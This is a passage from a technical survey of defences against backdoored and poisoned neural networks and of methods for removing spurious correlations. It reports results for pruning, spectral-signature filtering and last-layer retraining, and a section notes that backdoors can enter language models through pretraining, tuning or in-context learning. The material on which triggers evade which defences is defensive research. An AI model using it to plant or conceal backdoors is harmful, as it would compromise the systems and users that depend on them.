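Like EGEM, the method treats inactivity on clean data as suspicious, but it deletes the inactive neurons completely. It first deletes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, then those that respond only to the trigger, and then neurons that the task needs. In the experiments, attack success collapsed only after 68–82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't observe this collapse and therefore has to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls. Fine-tuning then recovers some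 of the lost accuracy.

The researchers tested three networks, each with a different trigger: a particular pair of sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for spoken digits, and a Post-it note for traffic signs. The traffic sign attack counted as successful if it caused any wrong answer, which makes it harder to prevent. Each cell gives accuracy on clean inputs, followed by the attack success rate.

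| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |

Fine-tuning alone left much of the backdoor in place on digits and signs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to silent neurons receiving no gradient, the same obstacle as in the retraining that Linhardt and colleagues tested. But this does not explain why fine-tuning alone was enough on faces.

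### When the trigger and the task share neurons

Pruning by activity works only if the trigger and the task use separate neurons. Liu and colleagues also tested networks in which they shared neurons. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were silent on both clean and triggered inputs, so deleting them had no effect on the backdoor. Any further pruning damaged both the task and the backdoor, and clean accuracy was below 23% by the time attack success fell. On spoken digits, pruning could still reduce attack success to 13%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the neurons were separate.

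The fine-tuning step helps here because clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so training can change them. The full method reduced attack success to zero on faces and digits and to 36.6% on traffic signs, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning without pruning did as well on faces but left attack success at 52% on digits.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, find and prune neurons that become harmful after a small change to their weights. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), needs neither the trigger nor fine-tuning.

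Suppose a backdoor neuron receives a weighted input of 2 from a clean picture and has a bias of −2.2. The sum is −0.2, and the neuron outputs zero because the sum is negative. If someone increases the weights by 40% and shrinks the bias by 40%, the sum becomes 2.8 − 1.32 = 1.48, and the neuron now pushes the prediction towards the target class even though the picture has no trigger. When Wu and Wang chose such changes to cause as many errors as possible, networks with a backdoor made more errors than clean ones, mostly by predicting the target class.

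ANP gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and looks for the masks that minimise

$$\alpha\,L(\mathbf{m},\mathbf{1}) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_k|,\,|\xi_k|\le\epsilon} L(\mathbf{m}+\boldsymbol{\delta},\;\mathbf{1}+\boldsymbol{\xi}) .$$

Here $L(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{t})$ is the loss on clean pictures after multiplying each neuron's weights by its entry in $\mathbf{s}$ and its bias by its entry in $\mathbf{t}$. The relative changes $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ to neuron $k$ can be no larger than $\epsilon$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second makes it stable under the worst small change. The algorithm repeats two steps:

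1. Start from random small changes and adjust them once in the direction that increases the loss.
2. Adjust the masks to reduce the combined loss.

After 2,000 rounds, it deletes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. In the example, a mask of 0 leaves a weighted input of at most 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 after the change, which is too small to overcome the bias of −1.32, so the neuron stays inactive.

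A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred pictures are enough to learn the masks. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean pictures.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | Clean accuracy, no defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small fixed pattern | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
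| Blend, a pattern over the whole picture | 100.0% | 65.4% | 0.5% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Input-aware trigger, one target class | 98.5% | 20.7% | 0.9% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Input-aware trigger, several target classes | 92.9% | 32.4% | 0.9% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Clean-label | 99.9% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Clean-label with wavy stripes | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 93.6% | 91.6% | 93.4% |

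ANP lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and Fine-Pruning by 2.0. Fine-tuning with large training steps removed the backdoors nearly as well as ANP but lowered clean accuracy by 7 points.

The backdoor neurons still have to be distinguishable from useful ones. When Wu and Wang learned the masks without the small changes, pruning more than 5% of the neurons removed the BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy fell significantly because the pruned neurons included useful ones. Changes that are too strong make many neurons look suspicious. Against Blend, using ten adjustments per round instead of one raised the attack success after pruning from 0.5% to 31.3%. A user can't measure attack success on an unknown trigger, so Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor and using it to choose the settings.

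### Filtering by spectral signatures

A developer who has the training data can try to delete the poisoned samples instead. Tran and colleagues' method assumes that a network represents these samples differently from the rest of their class because the trigger is a strong cue for the label.

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, collect the activations $R(x_i)$ of its samples at a late layer and subtract their average $\hat{R}$.
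3. Find the top singular direction $\mathbf{v}$ of these centred activations, the direction in which they vary most.
4. Give each sample the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \bigl[(R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot\mathbf{v}\bigr]^2 .$$

5. Delete the samples with the highest scores from every class. The number deleted per class is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, which the developer has to guess.
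6. Train a new network on the rest.

The researchers prove that this separates the two populations if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of each population in any direction. The proof therefore requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24.5σ when 1% is.

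The filter removed every poisoned picture in nine of 16 main tests on CIFAR-10 and left 57 of 250 in the worst case. After retraining, attack success was within one percentage point of its level in a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. But with 250 poisoned pictures in one class, the filter removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed are clean.

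### A rare subgroup with a higher score than the poison

The proof applies equally to any small group that lies far from the rest of its class, because no step in it refers to a trigger. Suppose 1,000 pictures have the label "cow", and two numbers give the position of each one. For simplicity, pictures of the same kind share a position.

| Pictures labelled "cow" | Number | Position | Outlier score |
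|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 940 | (0, 0) | 0.1 |
| Cows on sand | 40 | (0, 8) | 58 |
| Other animals with a trigger | 20 | (10, 0) | 2.4 |

A small group increases the variance by roughly its share times its squared distance, which is 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 for the cows on sand and 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 for the poisoned pictures. The top direction therefore points towards the cows on sand, even though the poisoned pictures are further away. A developer who correctly guesses that 20 pictures are poisoned deletes 30, and all 30 are cows on sand. The backdoor remains, and the network loses three quarters of the examples from which it could learn to recognise a cow without grass.

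If 15 of the cows on sand had been on grass instead, the top direction would point towards the trigger. The filter would then delete all 20 poisoned pictures, along with the ten next-highest-scoring pictures, which would be cows on sand. It would also delete the 30 highest-scoring pictures from each class that contains no poison, all of them legitimate, such as camels on grass.

Tran and colleagues tested a class with subgroups by merging cats and dogs into "pets". The filter still removed nearly all the poisoned pictures. But cats and dogs each made up about half of the clean pictures in the class, so this is weak evidence about rare subgroups. The researchers also did not record which clean pictures the filter removed.

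### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

They support this with two kinds of example. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The pictures were fairly realistic, but the trained network became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The second uses unmodified training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that deer antlers work the same way on CIFAR-10. An attacker could use either as a trigger. To flag the hats but not the antlers, a detector would therefore need some way to distinguish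 them, and the training data do not record whether anyone put a feature there on purpose.

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, and it fails when that assumption is false:

- Spectral signatures and similar filters assume that poisoned samples lie apart from clean ones in the network's activations.
- Some methods assume that the trigger has a certain form, such as a small size. The hats do not fit this.
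- Others assume that training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Some clean-label attacks violate this.
- Methods that guarantee resistance to a limited number of poisoned samples assume that features found in many samples are enough for good accuracy. Feldman's work on rare cases suggests that they often are not.

The argument consists of demonstrations, and a developer still has some practical options. In a dirty-label attack, a person can see that a plane has been wrongly labelled "bird". Checking labels does not help with the hats, where every label is correct.

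Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with the feature changes the network's output on examples that have it. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They then deleted the samples that seemed to share the strongest feature, usually 10% of the data.

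In eight tests, this brought accuracy on triggered pictures to 83–85%, close to clean accuracy. Spectral signatures reached 72–86% against clean-label attacks, but 31%, 14%, 78% and 13% in the four dirty-label tests. In two of those four, 5% of the dataset was poisoned. If all the poisoned pictures were in one class, they made up about a third of it, so they were hardly outliers. ISPL, an earlier method based on the third assumption, reached 82–86% in seven of the eight tests and lost less than a percentage point of clean accuracy.

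Deleting the strongest feature lowered clean accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.3 points. When 1.5% of the data is poisoned and the method deletes 10%, at least 85% of the deleted pictures are clean. These may well include rare cases, since the paper's example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, for which a single extra picture quickly improves accuracy. The researchers reply that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger. This is reasonable for security, but a network trained without the rare breed still can't recognise it.

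### Independent comparisons of image defences

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and completed about 2,800 runs of their own. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Attackers can design backdoors to survive a particular defence, but only about 58% of the papers considered such an attacker.

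In these runs, spectral signatures often preserved accuracy but left the backdoors active, which agrees with most of the dirty-label results of Khaddaj and colleagues. On ImageNet, Metasift, which screens the data before training, was the only tested defence that worked well. It kept attack success at or below 1% with accuracy of about 66–80%, while the others either left the backdoor in place or destroyed the network's accuracy. But Metasift failed on CIFAR-100 against a difficult clean-label attack, where it stopped the backdoor only by reducing accuracy to single digits.

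The comparison did not include Fine-Pruning or ANP. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested both in *TARE*, using BackdoorBench, a standard collection of attacks and defences. On CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning reduced attack success to 5% or less in all 11 networks with a BadNets backdoor, which is triggered by a small fixed pattern. Against four other attacks, Fine-Pruning, fine-tuning and a related method called NAD reached that level in only one of 69 cases in total. Success against BadNets is therefore a poor guide to how well these defences work in general.

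Xu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a defence loses when there is no backdoor to remove. They applied it to a "twin", a network trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to create a backdoor. In the BadNets tests, Fine-Pruning lowered the twins' accuracy by 1.05 points, although the results imply that the poisoned networks gained about 0.2. The loss depended heavily on how much clean data the defender had. In a separate test on networks without a backdoor, it was 3.8 points with 1% of the data and 0.3 with all of it.

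ANP lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.5 points. But BackdoorBench sets ANP's pruning threshold using attack success on the test set, which a real defender can't do. When the threshold was set without this information, the drop was 6.4 points, much more than the 1.5-point average that Wu and Wang reported on poisoned networks.

Some published gains in accuracy come from a fault in the benchmark's configuration. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, a setting prevents the learning rate from decreasing, so the poisoned networks are under-trained. Any defence that includes fine-tuning then finishes their training and appears to improve accuracy. For one of these attacks, WaNet, Fine-Pruning raised the twins' accuracy by 1.7 points with the faulty setting but lowered it by 0.9 points after the setting was corrected. Two of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full based a claim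 of no accuracy loss on such results.

Pruning also did badly on object detectors, which locate objects in pictures. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested Fine-Pruning thresholds from 10% to 90% and found no workable compromise between blocking the attack and preserving performance on clean pictures. On three detectors, attack success fell below 50% only at thresholds above 50–70%, where the detectors hardly worked on clean pictures. A falling attack success rate can therefore mean the network is broken. Against one family of attacks, pruning increased attack success.

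### Language models

In text, a trigger can be a particular word, a sentence structure or a writing style. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested several ways to choose what to prune in models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. After gradient-based pruning, the HiddenKiller attack still succeeded on about 32% of triggered inputs, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. The StyleBkd attack succeeded on 28% after the best pruning method, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed at about 92–93%.

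Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models of computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks that succeed every time with 1% of the training data poisoned. Such small shares are difficult for the method because the smaller the share, the further the poisoned samples must lie from the rest for the method's proof to apply.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, notes that backdoors can enter a language model during pretraining, instruction tuning or training on human feedback. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model has the data for only the last of these stages, and filtering that data cannot remove a backdoor planted earlier. The report also lists in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A backdoor planted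 this way is in neither the weights nor the training data, so neither pruning nor removing training samples can remove it.

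## What accuracy is gained and lost, and how the amount of removal is chosen

Unlike a planted trigger, a natural spurious feature such as the background in Waterbirds helps to predict the class. A network that stops using it loses real information, so a successful remedy may lower average accuracy on similar data. Collateral damage adds to this expected loss, and average accuracy does not show how much of the fall each causes.

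### Telling expected loss from collateral damage

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives an extreme case of expected loss of accuracy. The task was to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the class 95% of the time. An ordinary network reached 99.2% on test pictures with the same correlations and 0% in the worst group. A network that used only the animal could reach only about 73%, so a perfect remedy would lower accuracy on those test pictures by about 26 points. Networks trained with all four cues randomised reached 70.9% in the worst group, close to the 73% limit, so collateral damage was probably small.

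Removing a spurious feature should lower accuracy only on pictures where that feature pointed to the right class. Three measurements help reveal collateral damage, which can occur on any picture.

- **Accuracy on pictures without the feature.** If a remedy makes a network worse at recognising birds on a plain background, it has damaged the recognition of birds.
- **Accuracy in each group.** Removing a misleading cue should help, so a fall in a group where the cue was misleading is a sign of damage.
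- **Accuracy of a reference network trained on balanced data.** Suppose a remedy lowers accuracy on landbirds over land from 99% to 85%, and the reference network reaches 92%. About 7 points of the fall are then expected, and the other 7 are collateral damage.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made the first kind of measurement by replacing the backgrounds with uniform grey. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

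| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the class 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The three networks trained with backgrounds recognised birds on grey almost equally well, although they differed greatly in how much they relied on the background. The network in the last row was trained only on birds on grey, so it cannot have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, yet it did badly when backgrounds appeared. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore result from unfamiliar backgrounds as well as from reliance on the correlation.

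Grey pictures have their own weakness, because a network may treat a missing feature as evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues point this out for pictures in which the spurious feature is a handwritten 0 or 1. A blank space looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels.

### A break-even calculation for Waterbirds

Whether a remedy is worth its cost depends on how often each group occurs in use. When Mulchandani and Kim deleted the hardest majority samples from Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.81% to 90.93%, a gain of 16.12 points. Mean accuracy fell from 98.10% to 92.48%, a loss of 5.62 points. Let $q$ be the share of cases in use that come from the worst group, and let the change in mean accuracy stand in for the change in all other cases. Deletion then improves overall accuracy if

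$$16.12\,q > 5.62\,(1-q), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q > \frac{5.62}{5.62+16.12} \approx 26\% .$$

Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training pictures. If they are the worst group and stay that rare, deletion lowers overall accuracy.

The mean is an imperfect stand-in because it already includes the worst group, but correcting for this raises the threshold only to about 27%. A more serious simplification is that the calculation leaves out the other unusual combination, landbirds on water, which probably gains from the remedy too. If both groups gain 16.12 points, the remedy breaks even when they together make up about 30% of cases. The worst group may also change after deletion, in which case the original worst group gained more than 16.12 points.

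The same calculation for the other methods in Mulchandani and Kim's comparison gives very different thresholds.

| Dataset and method | Worst group | Mean | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, deleting the hardest majority samples | +16.1 | −5.6 | 26% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | +11.2 | −4.9 | 30% |
| Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting | +15.4 | −1.1 | 7% |
| MultiNLI, deleting the hardest majority samples | +10.0 | −1.7 | 15% |
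| MultiNLI, group DRO | +11.8 | −1.4 | 11% |
| MultiNLI, deep feature reweighting | +5.6 | −0.3 | 5% |

The method with the lowest threshold is not always the best choice. On MultiNLI, deep feature reweighting has the lowest threshold, but group DRO gives higher overall accuracy once more than about 15% of cases come from the worst group. On Waterbirds, deletion beats deep feature reweighting only if more than 86% of cases come from the worst group, and deletion's advantage in that group is small enough to be due to chance.

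Some errors are also more harmful than others. If the worst group stays at 1.2% of cases, an error there must be about 30 times as harmful as any other error for deletion to be worthwhile. That might be true of a missed cancer, but not of a misidentified duck.

When a safety requirement sets a minimum accuracy for every group, that minimum takes priority over average accuracy. If the minimum is 90%, the original network fails because its accuracy on the worst group is 74.81%, no matter how rare that group is. Among the methods that pass, the developer can still choose the one that loses the least average accuracy, which here is deep feature reweighting, with 90.2% on the worst group. Average accuracy is also a poor guide when someone, such as an attacker, can choose the inputs, because every input may then come from the worst group.

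### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps all the features the network has learned and changes the weights the last layer gives them.

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Take pictures with group labels, preferably ones the network has not trained on, and cut every group to the size of the smallest.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to these pictures by logistic regression. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights encourages the new layer to ignore irrelevant features.
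4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Using held-out validation images, the method reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy and 94.2% mean accuracy on Waterbirds. For hair colour on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while mean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

Unlike pruning, retraining the last layer can also give more weight to the bird. But the network still encodes the background, and later retraining the last layer on biased data can restore the background's influence. The method also fails if the core feature doesn't reach the last layer in usable form.

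Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this failure in pictures that combine a simple digit with a harder object, like those in which Shah and colleagues had found an extreme simplicity bias. Networks trained from scratch on pictures where the digit always matched the class had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new classifier fitted to the networks' internal features could still recover the harder object with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. Cars and trucks also became recoverable when the digit matched the class only 99% of the time.

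Researchers retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures to make the network rely more on shape and less on texture. When shape and texture suggested different classes, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised the share to 81.4% and lowered accuracy to 60.3%. Retraining the last layer on both original and altered pictures raised the share to 30.6% and lowered accuracy only to 74.5%. The last layer therefore controls part of the preference for texture, and earlier layers control much of the rest.

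Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Alavi compared retraining the last layer with retraining the whole network, using the same kind of edited pictures for both. On a pretrained network for birds, accuracy in the worst group was 95.7% with last-layer retraining and 98.2% with full retraining. On the cat and dog network, which had started from random weights, it was only 19.0% with last-layer retraining and 71.3% with full retraining. That network seems never to have learned a usable representation of the animals.

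### Five methods with eight minority samples

Most published comparisons give each method plenty of minority samples. Delzer and Bender tested five methods with very few. Their five datasets each have two classes and one known spurious feature:

- **Squares** are artificial pictures of a dark or bright square, and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature.
- **CelebA Smiling** has a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces.
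- **CelebA Blond** has gender as the spurious feature.
- **Camelyon17** contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The colour of an image depends on which of two hospitals it came from.
- **Follicles** contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to judge their maturity, which correlates with their size.

For each of the first four, the researchers made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the feature matches the class in 98% of the pictures in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the feature splits one class evenly and the other 98:2. Each minority group has eight training and two validation pictures. The researchers left Follicles in its natural proportions, with 93 training pictures in the smallest group.

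All methods started from the same biased ResNet-18, which had been trained from random weights. Deep feature reweighting refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training data. Group DRO continued to train the whole network. P-ClArC projected out the direction of the spurious feature and then fine-tuned the model. RR-ClArC instead penalized the square of how fast the output changed along that direction during fine-tuning.

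Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change each training picture just enough for the network to change its prediction. If a teacher still sees the original class, the network must have reacted to something irrelevant, such as the watermark, so CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. This produces more of the rare combinations. Here the researchers used the new pictures to fine-tune only the last layer.

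The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first averaged over the four groups and then for the worst group. Every method that needs group labels received correct ones. The last row averages the nine results.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
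| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
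| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
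| **Average** | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It led RR-ClArC by five points on that measure but by only three in worst-group accuracy, and on asymmetric Camelyon17 it lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not determine why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

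CFKD had an advantage in the comparison because its teacher supplied knowledge that the other methods did not have. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Bender is also the lead author of CFKD. P-ClArC was less accurate on average, but it took a minute or two to fine-tune and improved average group accuracy on every dataset.

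Deep feature reweighting did much worse on the eight small datasets than on Waterbirds. It had only 32 pictures to learn from, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before correction, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where it had 372 pictures and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, it came second. The researchers note that held-out pictures would probably have helped, but they gave every method the same data. Starting from random weights may also have hurt, given Alavi's result for the cat and dog network.

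### When nobody has labelled the groups

Four of the five methods need group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to get them with spectral relevance analysis, which computes a heatmap for each picture and groups similar heatmaps. It worked almost perfectly on Squares. On the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, it assigned 30 pictures to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. It produced no usable labels for gender.

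Sometimes the analysis instead grouped some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and some faces by background colour. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew most of them by hand on plots of the data. They already knew which feature they were looking for, but a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not.

Poor labels usually weakened the corrections. On Follicles, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. But P-ClArC improved from 76.6% to 78.3% with the worse labels, which suggests that chance affected the choice of settings.

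### Choosing how much to remove

A developer who knows the value of $q$ can try several amounts of removal, $r$, and choose the one with the highest

$$q\,A_{\text{worst}}(r) + (1-q)\,A_{\text{other}}(r) ,$$

where the two terms contain the accuracy in the worst group and in all other cases. If there is a required minimum instead, the developer can look for the amount that meets it at the lowest cost. Both approaches need enough minority pictures in the validation set. With $n$ pictures and a true accuracy of $a$, the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 90% accuracy, this is 21 points for two pictures, 4 points for 56 and 2 points for 225.

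With only two validation pictures from a minority group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right on 40% of the group after a correction will classify both pictures correctly 16% of the time. If a developer tries 20 equally poor settings and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is about 97%. Real settings give related results, so the true chance is lower, but a wide search still favours settings that score well by chance.

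Delzer and Bender found that the settings with the highest validation accuracy were not always the best on test data. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC acted after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it acted after the sixth. On Follicles, changing only how the direction was estimated would have raised accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%. RR-ClArC has more settings and was more sensitive to them. With automatically found labels on CelebA Smiling, its 20 best settings by validation accuracy varied widely in test accuracy, and the top-ranked setting was among the poor performers. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting were less affected because they had few settings to choose from.

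When minority samples are scarce, comparing a few settings fixed in advance is therefore safer than searching hundreds. The amount of removal may matter less than other choices. Mulchandani and Kim report that deletion worked well at every rate they tried, from 25% to 75% on Waterbirds and from 20% to 33% on MultiNLI. A developer with no minority samples has to use a rule based on clean accuracy, such as the slack in PCA-EGEM. Kirichenko and colleagues note that most methods already use group-labelled pictures to choose settings, and recommend also training the network on those pictures.

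### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Each of Delzer and Bender's datasets had one designated spurious feature, but real data often have several. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another, and named the effect after the game Whac-a-Mole. Alavi later derived a condition under which this happens in a simple model, where each feature counts as a vote for a class, with weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ if the feature matches the class with probability $p$.

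Suppose the bird's vote is 2.4, the background's is 2.9 and a watermark's is 2.2. The bird and the watermark count toward the right class and the background toward the wrong one, so the total is 2.4 + 2.2 − 2.9 = 1.7, and the prediction is right. If the developer removes the watermark's influence, the total falls to −0.5, and the prediction is wrong. The background's vote has not changed, but it now determines the prediction, so reliance on the background, measured by changed predictions, has increased.

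In the worst case, when both cues mislead, the total still rises from −2.7 to −0.5. Removing the background instead would leave a total of at least 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2 in every group, so all predictions would be right whenever the bird is clear. A developer should therefore start with the strongest shortcut and does not have to remove every one.

Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark by randomising one or both cues in the training pictures. The table shows accuracy in the groups where one cue misleads and the other helps, and in the worst group.

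| Cue randomised | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | | 85.8% |
| Both | | | 98.2% |

Randomising one cue lowered accuracy by about four to six points where the other cue was misleading, but raised it by 19 to 27 points in the worst group. The loss was much larger in the cat and dog pictures, where the animal is a weak cue, with accuracy falling by an average of 32.7 points in the affected groups. Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to the examples a first network gets wrong, had a similar side effect on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a nearby object are both spurious cues. It closed the accuracy gap for the background but widened the gap for the object to 16.4 points.

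These experiments edited training pictures, but pruning should have the same side effect, since the argument requires only that one cue stops contributing to the prediction. Removing samples can also strengthen the correlation between a second cue and the label. Suppose 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds have a watermark, along with 5% of all other pictures. About 9% of waterbirds then have one. If a developer balances the backgrounds by keeping only 56 waterbirds on water, about 43% of the remaining waterbirds have a watermark, which makes it a better predictor of the label for the new network.

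A test that changes one cue at a time can miss a second shortcut. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures, changing one rarely altered the prediction because the other seven were enough to determine it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the network's score, even when the predicted class stayed the same, revealed all eight.
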